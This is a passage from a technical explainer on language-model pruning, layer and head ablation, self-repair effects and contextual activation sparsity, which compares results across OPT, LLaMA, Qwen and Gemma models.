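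Gradual deletion makes the results still harder to interpret. On LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, Randrianantenaina and colleagues obtained a perplexity of 34.17 when they deleted all the weights at once and then trained, 22.04 when they deleted them in four stages, and 20.98 with 32 stages, all with the same amount of training. At 50% sparsity, a single cut was slightly better than several. They attribute the difference at 90% to the size of the cut, since a little training can repair a small cut but not a very large one. In gradual deletion, each stage after the first removes weights from a model that training has already altered. A low score at that point means that the weight matters little to the altered model, but it may have mattered more in the original.

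Quite different masks can also give nearly the same perplexity. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B to 50% sparsity by ranking all its weights together, one query matrix in the first layer kept only 0.7% of its weights, while an MLP output matrix in the third layer kept 71.5%. Perplexity was 6.66. When they instead removed half of the weights in every matrix, it was 6.58. Many of the weights deleted under one mask must have survived under the other. At least after retraining, then, whether a weight can be removed depends on which other weights remain.

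Jang and colleagues also compared pruned models with smaller, unpruned models that have about as many weights. When they removed 90.5% of OPT-1.3B's weights and retrained it, its perplexity rose from 14.61 to 25.23. That is only slightly better than the 27.60 of OPT-125M, an unpruned model about a tenth the size of OPT-1.3B. If the deleted weights had been unused, perplexity should have stayed near 14.61, though longer retraining might have brought it closer. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a similarly small advantage, with a perplexity of 12.03 at 67% sparsity, compared with 12.87 for the unpruned Qwen2.5-0.5B.

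Perplexity also understates the loss of ability. At 95% sparsity, the retrained LLaMA-2-7B averaged 39.7% on the seven multiple-choice tests, about 4 points above guessing. The unpruned model averaged 59.7%.

### Do larger models tolerate more removal?

To compare models of different sizes, one can divide each model's perplexity after pruning by its perplexity before pruning. Raw perplexities are hard to compare across model families because different families split text into different tokens.

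Larger models usually degrade less than smaller ones when pruned to the same sparsity without retraining. Randrianantenaina and colleagues found that pruning to 70% sparsity with SparseGPT multiplied perplexity by 8.5 for OPT-125M and 3.4 for OPT-1.3B, and by 5.1 for LLaMA-2-7B and 4.0 for LLaMA-2-13B. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the factor was 3.6 for Qwen3-4B and 2.9 for Qwen3-8B. The pattern is less regular at 90% sparsity, where the factor was about 250 for LLaMA-2-7B, 265 for LLaMA-2-13B and 81 for LLaMA-2-70B, though all three models were unusable.

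*Prune, Update and Trim* reports results for more model sizes, although its method removes whole neurons and attention heads and adjusts some of those that remain. At 50% sparsity, perplexity rose by a factor of 5.2 for Qwen3-0.6B, 3.9 for the 1.7B model, 3.0 for 4B, 2.9 for 8B, 2.1 for 14B and 2.0 for 32B. The factor falls with each increase in size, which makes this the clearest evidence that larger models tolerate pruning better.

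Retraining removes most of the advantage that larger models have when pruned. At 90% sparsity, Randrianantenaina and colleagues' gradual method multiplied perplexity by 3.8 for LLaMA-2-7B, 3.6 for the 13B model and 3.5 for the 70B model. Among OPT models, the larger one did worse, with perplexity rising by a factor of 3.7 for the 1.3B model and 2.9 for the 125M model. Jang and colleagues reported a factor of 1.9 for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B at the same sparsity.

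These comparisons may be unfair to the larger models. Randrianantenaina and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens and let a smaller share of the weights change in the larger ones, at most 1.2% for LLaMA-2-7B and 0.6% for LLaMA-2-70B. At 99% sparsity, Jang and colleagues' LLaMA-2-13B had a perplexity of 22.07, worse than the 7B model's 19.67, despite having nearly twice as many weights left. This may be because they trained the 13B model with a learning rate a fifth as large.

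The comparison changes if one holds the number of surviving weights fixed instead of the share. LLaMA-2-7B at 80% sparsity and LLaMA-2-13B at 90% both keep about 1.3 billion weights. With SparseGPT, perplexity was 119 for the 7B model and 1,294 for the 13B model. With the gradual method, it was 14.17 and 17.50. The 13B model is better before pruning but worse after being cut to the same size. Its additional weights can't simply be spare copies, or a good method could have removed them and left a model at least as good as the smaller one.

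### Do models trained on more data tolerate less?

Developers now train models on far more text per weight than they used to. Meta trained LLaMA-2-7B on about 300 tokens per weight. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on about 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 4,400 per weight. A model that has to store more in each weight might have less spare capacity, so one might expect deleting weights to damage Qwen3-8B more than LLaMA-2-7B.

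Jang and colleagues pruned LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen3-8B with the same code, and perplexity rose less in Qwen3-8B. With 70% of the weights deleted, Wanda raised perplexity by a factor of 12.8 for LLaMA-2-7B and 7.2 for Qwen3-8B, while SparseGPT raised it by factors of 4.8 and 2.9. With gradual deletion and retraining, the factors at 95% were 2.5 and 2.3. Qwen3-8B is slightly larger, but the difference between these two models was greater than the difference between the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2.

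Results for Meta's Llama 3.2 models suggest the opposite. Meta trained them on up to 9 trillion tokens, or about 2,800 per weight for the 3B model. In tests by Randrianantenaina and colleagues, pruning the 3B model to 70% sparsity with SparseGPT multiplied its perplexity by 8.8. The same pruning multiplied perplexity by 3.4 for OPT-1.3B, an older Meta model trained on a collection of only about 180 billion tokens. Size can't explain why the Llama model was more fragile, because it is more than twice as large.

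*UniPruning* (Ding, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast among recent models at 60% sparsity. The method trains a copy of the model to learn a ranking of the weights, then uses that ranking to remove weights from the original model, leaving the rest unchanged. Perplexity rose by a factor of 5.0 for Llama-3.2-1B and 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only by 1.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.8 for Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 7B model received nearly as much text per weight as Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity rose by a factor of 1.7 for LLaMA-2-13B, which was trained on far less text per weight.

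Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 partly by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training them to imitate larger models. That first pruning may already have taken the parts that were easiest to remove, which would make these models fragile no matter how long Meta had trained them.

Comparisons across papers are too imprecise to settle the matter. Ding and colleagues measured a perplexity of 66.00 for Llama-3.2-3B pruned to 60% sparsity with Wanda, while Randrianantenaina and colleagues measured 31.23, although both groups calibrated on 128 sequences from C4. Ding and colleagues used longer stretches of text, but the two groups' perplexities for the unpruned model, 7.29 and 7.81, differ far less.

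Qwen3-8B therefore shows that more training data per weight doesn't reliably make a model fragile. These results can't rule out some effect, though, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training text. A cleaner test would prune copies of one model saved at different points in its training, so that only the amount of training differed.

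## What happens when whole attention heads or layers are removed?

The pruning methods described so far choose weights one at a time. Removing a whole head or layer takes out its useful weights along with its useless ones. Trained models often still lose little performance, partly because the removal changes what the remaining parts compute.

### Attention heads

Early evidence came from translation models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from an English-to-French transformer by multiplying the heads' outputs by zero. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Removing a single one changed the score significantly in only 8 cases, and in half of those the score rose.

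Michel and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively from across the whole model. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads before its score dropped noticeably. BERT, an older language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose about 40%. Beyond those points, performance dropped sharply in both models. The models therefore could not do without most of their heads at once, even though almost any single encoder head was dispensable.

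The same gap between single and joint effects appears when choosing which heads to remove first. Ranking heads by how much removing each one alone hurt performance worked less well for joint removal than ranking them by an estimate based on the slope of the loss. The estimate used the absolute value of the slope for each example, as Molchanov and colleagues do.

Heads also matter more in some layers than in others. Most layers still worked with just one head. But in the last layer of the attention that connects the translation to the English sentence, removing all but the best head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

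Many more heads can be removed if they are chosen better. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained a gate for each head and penalised open gates. In an English–Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. The heads that survived longest tended to have recognisable, often linguistic, roles.

### Deleting and swapping layers

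In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, then ran the altered models on a million tokens of text. Without retraining, the altered models made the same top prediction as the originals 72% to 95% of the time. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of neighbouring layers matters less than their presence.

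The first layer was an exception, because deleting or moving it spread the model's predictions over many tokens and made them nearly useless. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer works as an extension of the embedding, turning each token's vector into the form that later layers use. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that only the first layer was essential in its tests. Deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

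Results for the last layer vary between model families. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia but left most of GPT-2's predictions unchanged. GPT-2 was also more robust in general. Lad and colleagues point out that its layers are smaller and that its developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted many layers at once. To choose which n consecutive layers to remove, they measured the angle between the residual stream vectors entering and leaving each possible block at the last token of a text. They averaged this angle over many texts and deleted the block with the smallest average. Then they usually "healed" the model by training small additions to its weights on 164 or 328 million tokens.

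They tested the pruned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Accuracy stayed nearly level as they deleted more layers, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after they had deleted about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Healing improved accuracy only modestly, so most of the tolerance to deletion was present before any retraining.

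The removable blocks were usually deep in the model but did not include the last layer, because blocks containing it changed the stream more than almost any others. Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers except the last, without measuring any angles. This simpler rule quickly ruined the models before healing, but after healing it worked nearly as well as the angle-based rule. They conclude that healing mainly repairs the mismatch where two previously separate layers now meet, and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. If so, much of the damage before healing came from the mismatch rather than from losing what the deleted layers computed.

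The deleted layers contributed to the model's predictions even where its MMLU score stayed level. A multiple-choice answer changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, so small changes in probability often leave the score unchanged. Even after healing, the loss on web text rose steadily with each further deletion. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also fell with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning.

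Another possible explanation is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. To test this, Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and its accuracy again stayed fairly level under pruning. The test is weak because writing out the reasoning had already lowered the intact model's accuracy from about 69% to 43%. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that layer pruning harms test-time scaling, the improvement a model gets from more computation before it answers.

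### Why a missing layer is survivable

When a layer is missing, the next one receives x instead of x + f(x). This is close to its usual input if the missing layer's update, f(x), is small compared with x. Each block also begins by rescaling its input to a standard length, so the input's direction matters more than its original length.

A small change from deleting one layer doesn't guarantee a small change from deleting twenty. Suppose the stream has length 100 and a layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles to it. Deleting that layer turns the next layer's input by 5.7°. If twenty such updates are at right angles to one another, their combined length is 44.7, and deleting all of them turns the stream by 24°. If all twenty point in the same direction, their combined length is 200 and the angle is 63°.

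This calculation leaves out changes in the later layers' updates, which are computed from the altered stream. Gromov and colleagues note that an error in an early layer passes through more later layers than an error in a deep one. The stream also has a smaller norm near the start of the model, so an update of a given size is larger relative to the stream there.

Comparisons between kinds of network support this explanation. The tuned lens paper cites earlier work on image networks, which found that networks with residual connections tolerate the deletion of a layer even without being trained for it. Networks without these connections do not, because each layer's output replaces its input instead of being added to it.

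### Do models use their depth efficiently?

If many deep layers make only small changes, a model might be deeper than it needs to be. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and using ten GSM8K problems for most measurements. The size of a layer's update relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers.

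Csordás and colleagues also skipped each layer in turn and measured how much each later layer's update changed. The later updates often changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, the computation at later tokens barely changed, apart from a few layers near the top. Yet for the token being predicted, the late layers affected the output about as much as the earlier ones did. They conclude that the late layers mostly make separate adjustments to the current prediction and don't build on one another's results.

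They found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems. They also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow Qwen model and those of a deeper one trained independently. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as one would expect if the deeper model performs similar computations in smaller steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports that Qwen2.5 models under-use their depth, across model sizes, training methods and tasks.

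Results are less uniform when the layers to delete are chosen separately for each input. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) varied the sequence of layers by input, so that a layer could run once, several times or not at all. In small pretrained models, the skipped layers were concentrated in a narrow middle region. In larger ones, they were spread across the middle and late layers. So no fixed set of late layers is unnecessary for every input.

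An under-used layer may still be needed. A late layer, for example, can have almost no influence on other layers and still be important, because its update goes straight into the prediction. Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open models, deeper ones generally perform better, even after allowing for other differences related to scale. Their evidence suggests that models gain less from extra depth than they could, but it doesn't show that existing models can lose half their layers without harm.

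### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the correct token. Removing the head would lower that logit by 2 if all later components kept their original outputs. But later heads now receive a different input and may change their outputs. If together they add 1.5 more than before, an ordinary ablation shows a drop of only 0.5.

The drop of 2 is the direct effect of the removal, and the drop of 0.5 is its total effect. The difference of 1.5 is called self-repair, and it offsets 75% of the direct effect. If only two tokens are plausible and the correct one originally leads by 3 logits, its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.92. Without self-repair, it would have fallen to 0.73.

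In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a model of about 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They then multiplied each later layer's output by the unembedding matrix to find how much it added to the logit of the original top token. The compensation is the total change in these later layers' contributions from the intact run.

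In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off. Across all the prompts, when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating such a layer would show only about 30% of its direct effect.

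This measure works only for parts that affect the logit directly. McGrath and colleagues found that the earliest layers had almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because removing them breaks computation in the later layers that use their outputs.

McGrath and colleagues tested whole attention layers on factual prompts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. It ranged from almost none to more than the head's direct effect, in which case removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Because of this variation, dividing the measured drop by a fixed number doesn't recover a head's direct effect.

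Some of this repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream and lowers this factor to S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If z is the correct token's original logit and D is the direct effect, then in a case where no other part reacts

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·z + (S/S′)·D

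With z = 10, D = −0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 reduction, even though no later head or neuron has compensated. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They call the figure rough because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100%.

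### Backups and counterweights

The 1.5 in the example above can arise in two ways. Later heads could be backups that contribute nothing in the intact model and add 1.5 once the first head is gone. Or they could subtract 1.5 in the intact model and stop when removing the first head leaves them nothing to subtract. The ablation shows a drop of 0.5 in both cases.

If the later heads are backups, the first head supplied 2 logits to the intact model, and the ablation understates its contribution. If the later heads were already subtracting 1.5 logits in the intact model, the first head's net contribution was only 0.5, so the ablation measures it correctly and the direct effect overstates the head's importance.

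The best-known backup heads are in GPT-2-small. In prompts such as one where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, three "name-mover" heads raise the logit of "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that this logit exceeds that of "John" by 2.57 on average, and that removing all three heads changes the gap by only 0.28. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

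Gong and colleagues looked for backups by measuring the effect of removing each of the other heads, once with the three name movers present and once without them. They then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best method they tested that used only the intact model. They also prove that a completely inactive backup can get the same score as a useless head under any method that uses only the intact model and scores heads one at a time. A head that scores near zero in the intact model may therefore still become important when others are removed.

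The success of their search depended on which heads they removed first. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the figure fell from 94% to 40%, which is worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not just to any disturbance of the same size.

There is also strong evidence that models compensate through reduced suppression. McGrath and colleagues found that many late MLPs lower the logit of the intact model's leading token, and lower it less after an ablation. This reduction accounted for almost all the compensation when they ablated attention layer 23 of 32. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the same process to small groups of neurons that vary between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

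Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is generally an opposing influence that was present all along. They asked four models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half the effect on the answer. They then changed these neurons' values in steps, from those on one statement to those on a matching statement with the opposite answer. The response of another part of the model should stay level and then jump if that part switches on only after the signal disappears, but should follow a straight line if the part always opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's strength.

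Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, of which 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those 68 opposed the neurons' signal. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the response at two intermediate steps well. However, they had selected units whose outputs make words related to truth more or less likely, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. On the Mary and John task, the responses of seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all in the opposing direction. Gong and colleagues compared only two states, with the name movers present or absent, so they couldn't tell whether the response was gradual or abrupt.

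Whole layers can also oppose each other in this way. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the updates of adjacent layers in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity was around −0.2. If two updates have equal length, the second then cancels a fifth of the first. The pattern develops during training and occurs on nearly all tokens, without any ablation. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer's correction changed with it.

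Deleting a layer in such a model also removes part of what the next layer would have cancelled, so the damage can be smaller than the size of the deleted layer's update suggests. This can't be the whole reason models survive losing a layer, though, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, the more robust family in Lad and colleagues' deletion experiments.

It is less clear why models develop backups. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer reduces the error remaining in the current prediction, so a later head can do what an earlier one has left undone. As evidence, they report that the backup heads start moving names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. However, some common types of head, such as those that attend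 to the previous token, don't appear to have backups.

### How the replacement value changes the verdict

Self-repair can make a part look less important than it was. An unsuitable replacement value can have the opposite effect, through spoofing.

The error caused by removing a head can depend heavily on what replaces its output. Suppose a head's contribution to a logit has an average of μ and a variance of σ² across prompts, and changing it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Replacing the contribution with its average causes a mean squared error of σ². Replacing it with its value on a random other prompt causes an error of 2σ², since both the original and the replacement vary. Replacing it with zero causes an error of μ² + σ². With μ = 3 and σ = 1, the errors are 1, 2 and 10, and losing the average accounts for 9 of the 10.

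Li and Janson found the same order in GPT-2-small on the Mary and John task, where they ablated each attention head and MLP block in turn. They compared the usual replacements with optimal ablation, which replaces a part's value with the constant that does the least harm. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which uses the part's value from the same prompt with different names, much like the swap between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts.

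| Replacement | Damage relative to optimal ablation, median part | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.590 |
| Value from another prompt | 5.6 times | 0.828 |
| Average | 3.0 times | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.907 |

For the median part, the best constant would have avoided 89% of the damage measured by zero ablation. Even replacing with the average did three times as much damage as the best constant. No random replacement can do less expected damage than the best constant, because its expected damage is an average over constants that each do at least as much. Zero ablation also gave a noticeably different ranking of the parts, so the choice of replacement affects which parts look important as well as how important they look.

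Ahmad and colleagues show why zero is sometimes far from a neuron's neutral value. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so its neutral value is the midpoint, 3. Setting the neuron to 0 puts it 3 below neutral, while a false statement puts it only 1 below. This pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer on true statements and strengthens the evidence for the right answer on false ones. The same ablation would therefore make the neuron look very important on true statements and harmful on false ones.

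Zero ablation can also hide damage through the rescaling described earlier. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. Replacing the head's output with a value from other text reduced the final scaling factor on 91% of these tokens, using the average reduced it on 99%, and using zero reduced it on all of them. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. An unnatural input can therefore make a part look more or less important than it is, depending on how the rest of the model responds.

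Replacing a head's output with a better constant does not solve the problem of self-repair. In the example of the head that adds 2 logits, later heads could still add 1.5 even if the replacement carried no misleading information, and the measured drop would still be 0.5. Researchers have to hold the later parts of the model at their original outputs to measure what the head itself supplied. If they want to know whether the model can do without the head's function, they have to remove its backups too.

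## How much of the model does a single token need?

A model can skip far more of its weights when which ones it skips can change with each token than when pruning removes them permanently. Researchers have found that each input needs only a small set of attention heads and neurons, and that this set differs from input to input. They call this contextual sparsity.

### How a weight can have no effect

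A weight can have exactly zero effect on a token if its neuron is off. For example, if the two inputs to a ReLU neuron contribute +3 and −5, the sum is −2, so the neuron outputs 0. Its row of W_out then has no effect on the token, because zero times any weight is zero.

The input weights behave differently. Removing both leaves a sum of 0, and removing only the one that contributes +3 leaves −5, so the neuron stays off in either case. Removing only the one that contributes −5 leaves +3, which switches the neuron on. That weight therefore matters on this token, even though removing both weights changes nothing. More generally, removing a whole set of weights can be harmless even when removing only some of them is not.

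Skipping the whole neuron avoids this problem. It removes all the neuron's input and output weights at once, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, just as when it is off. Experiments on contextual sparsity mostly drop neurons and heads for this reason, and because computers can skip whole neurons more easily than scattered weights.

A group of weights can also have no effect because it reads a direction that the current input lacks. Suppose two weights, +1 and −1, read the difference between two numbers in the stream. If both numbers are 2, the contributions cancel, and removing both weights changes nothing. Some work splits matrices into pieces that each read a single direction, called parameter subcomponents. A subcomponent contributes nothing when the input is at right angles to the direction it reads.

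An input of 4,096 numbers is a single vector, with 4,095 independent directions at right angles to it. For any one token, a matrix that used only the input's own direction could therefore give the same output as the full matrix. This is true of any matrix, even a random one, so it isn't evidence of what training has done. Random weights also leave about half of a layer's ReLU neurons off, because a random sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so only sparsity beyond that level needs an explanation.

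### The Deja Vu experiment

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, measured contextual sparsity in three of Meta's OPT models, with 30, 66 and 175 billion weights. They ran each input through the full model, recorded which heads and neurons had large outputs, then ran the input again using only those. The two passes gave similar predictions or scores on all the tasks they tried, including predicting Wikipedia text and answering science questions.

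"Deja Vu" reports that, on average, up to 80% of the attention heads and 95% of the MLP neurons can be dropped for a given input, or about 85% of the weights in total. Because OPT-175B has twice as many weights in its MLPs as in its attention blocks, 80% and 95% would combine to 90%, so 85% is the safer figure to quote. Either figure is far more than these models could lose permanently without retraining.

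Liu and colleagues report that choosing neurons at random severely damaged the model. Accuracy also dropped, even at 50% sparsity, when they chose heads and neurons based on the token's original embedding, which identifies the word but contains nothing about the words around it. The heads and neurons a token needs therefore depend on its context as well as on which word it is.

Liu and colleagues expected sparsity in OPT's MLPs, where ReLU sets negative activations to zero, but not in attention, where nothing similar turns heads off. They found that heads with small outputs tended to spread their attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. In one example, the model had to predict "truck" in a sentence listing a fruit shipping company's vehicles. Two heads attended strongly to particular words, such as "shipping" and "like", while a third attended to everything about equally. Leaving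 out heads like the third did not affect the prediction.

Averaging helps explain why such a head has a small output. A head adds up vectors from earlier positions, weighted by how much it attends to each. If it attends equally to 100 vectors of length 1 that point in unrelated directions, its output has a length of about 0.1, compared with 1 if it attends to just one of them.

Small updates to the residual stream help the model work here, just as they do when a layer is missing. Liu and colleagues found that in OPT-175B the stream's direction hardly changed from one layer to the next, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 after the first layer. But the second pass leaves parts out of every layer at once, so its success is stronger evidence than a model still working with one layer missing.

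### Limits of the two-pass test

The first pass computes everything that the second pass leaves out. The test therefore shows that a small sufficient set exists for each input, but not that anyone could find it without running the full model.

Liu and colleagues trained small networks to predict which heads and neurons would have large outputs before the model computed them. With these predictors, OPT-175B's average accuracy did not fall until 75% of the model was missing. In separate tests, dropping 85% of the MLP neurons changed perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.82 to 10.80, and dropping half of the attention heads raised it to 10.87, an increase of 0.004 nats in the average loss. The sparsity is therefore regular enough for a small network to predict, which would be unlikely if the selected parts had merely happened to add up to the right answer.

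The figures also cover only what the current token needs for its own prediction. A head that doesn't affect that prediction may still matter for later tokens, which use the keys and values it computes at this position. Liu and colleagues kept a copy of the input to each skipped head so that they could calculate the missing keys and values if a later token needed them. *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) computes the keys and values of all heads for every token and, for the heads it skips, omits only the attention step.

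Liu and colleagues confirmed that different examples use different heads and neurons, and they note that other examples may use the parts left out for one. The test therefore doesn't show that 85% of the weights are unnecessary.

The OPT models are unusually suited to this kind of sparsity because they use ReLU neurons. Liu and colleagues dropped only 30% of the MLP neurons in BLOOM, and they attribute the lower figure to its different activation function.

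### Models whose neurons never switch off completely

Most recent language models have gated MLPs and use smoother functions than ReLU. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input. The model passes one of them, the gate, through a function such as SiLU, which maps z to z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and multiplies the result by the other sum. SiLU turns −2 into −0.24 and −5 into −0.03, while ReLU turns both into 0. A neuron therefore almost never outputs exactly 0, and nearly every weight has some effect on every token, so we can only ask how many neurons the model can lose before its results get noticeably worse.

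Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured how much of the model a single token needs in three model families. For each token and layer, they kept just enough of the values in a vector, starting with the largest in absolute value, to reach a chosen fraction of the vector's total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. If five neurons have values of 6, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the fraction is 90%, the first three add up to 9 of the total 10, so the last two are set to zero and the sparsity (the share of values that are zero) is 40%.

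They then lowered the fraction until average accuracy on nine tests fell by more than 1% of its original value. They call the highest sparsity before that point critical sparsity. The table gives it for the neurons' final outputs and for the gates alone.

| Model | Neuron outputs, pretrained | Neuron outputs, instruction-tuned | Gates, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2% | 50.0% | 22.8% |
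| Gemma3-4B | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69.5% | 78.8% | 42.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1% | 84.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.6% | 58.1% | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9% | 62.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.5% | 43.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.5% | 52.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.2% | 59.8% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 60.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7% | 69.4% | 48.0% |
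| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 68.8% | 40.2% |

Gated models can thus do without 44% to 84% of their MLP neurons on an average token, compared with 95% for OPT. A better selection method could narrow the gap, and Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because their rule is so simple. Like the two-pass test, the rule uses the neurons' values to select which to drop, so the model has already done most of the computation by then.

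The gates tolerate much less sparsity than the final outputs, because a neuron's output is its gate value multiplied by a second sum, and both numbers are needed to tell which neurons are unimportant. A gate value of −0.24 looks negligible, but if the second sum is 4, the neuron's output is −0.96. With a gate value of 3 and a second sum of 0.01, the output is only 0.03.

Differences in activation function probably explain much of the gap between OPT and the gated models. *BitSparse* (2026) found that an average of 92.7% of MLP activations were exactly zero in Nemotron-H-8B, an Nvidia model whose neurons square the output of a ReLU. Dropping those zeros doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, loses up to 1% of its accuracy when only 51.9% of its activations are dropped. The two models also differ in other ways, since Nemotron-H replaces most attention blocks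 with Mamba, another mechanism for carrying information forward.

Training also contributes to this sparsity. *BitSparse* tracked a small transformer with the same kind of neuron during training. About half of the activations were zero at the start, as expected from random weights, and that share quickly rose to 82%.

### Larger models need a smaller share but more weights

In the Gemma family, the tolerable share rises with every increase in size. The trend is weaker in the Llama models and irregular in the Qwen models, where the 3B model tolerates more than the 7B and 32B models. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that the Qwen trend is irregular because Alibaba did not scale the models' depth and width evenly.

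Gemma3-27B needs a smaller share of its MLP neurons than Gemma3-1B, but more of them in total. Gemma3-1B has about 180,000 in its 26 layers and needs half of them, or 89,000. Gemma3-27B has 1.33 million in 62 layers and needs 26%, or 345,000. Each neuron in the larger model also has nearly five times as many weights. By this measure, an average token needs about 0.3 billion MLP weights in the smaller model and 5.6 billion in the larger one, an eighteenfold increase. The larger model must be using most of these additional weights to make better, or at least different, predictions.

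Attention shows a similar trend with size. Shrestha and colleagues kept the heads with the largest outputs in each layer, set the other heads' outputs to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Keeping 30% of the heads raised perplexity by 5% in OPT-66B and 37.4% in OPT-6.7B, which correspond to increases of 0.05 and 0.32 nats in average loss. Keeping half of the heads raised perplexity modestly in every model they tested. OPT-66B has more heads per layer, so keeping 30% also leaves it with more heads.

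These results make the 80% figure for heads look optimistic. Liu and colleagues reported similar predictions and task scores at that level, but a 5% rise in perplexity might not show up in such a comparison. A head's importance may also depend on the text, or OPT-175B may tolerate losing more of its heads than OPT-66B.

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, also changes the share. It raises the tolerable sparsity from 74.1% to 84.1% in the largest Gemma model, and raises it in all three Llama models. Szatkowski and colleagues describe this difference as consistent across the architectures they tested, but tolerable sparsity falls in four of the six Qwen models.

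### Layers, tasks and tokens

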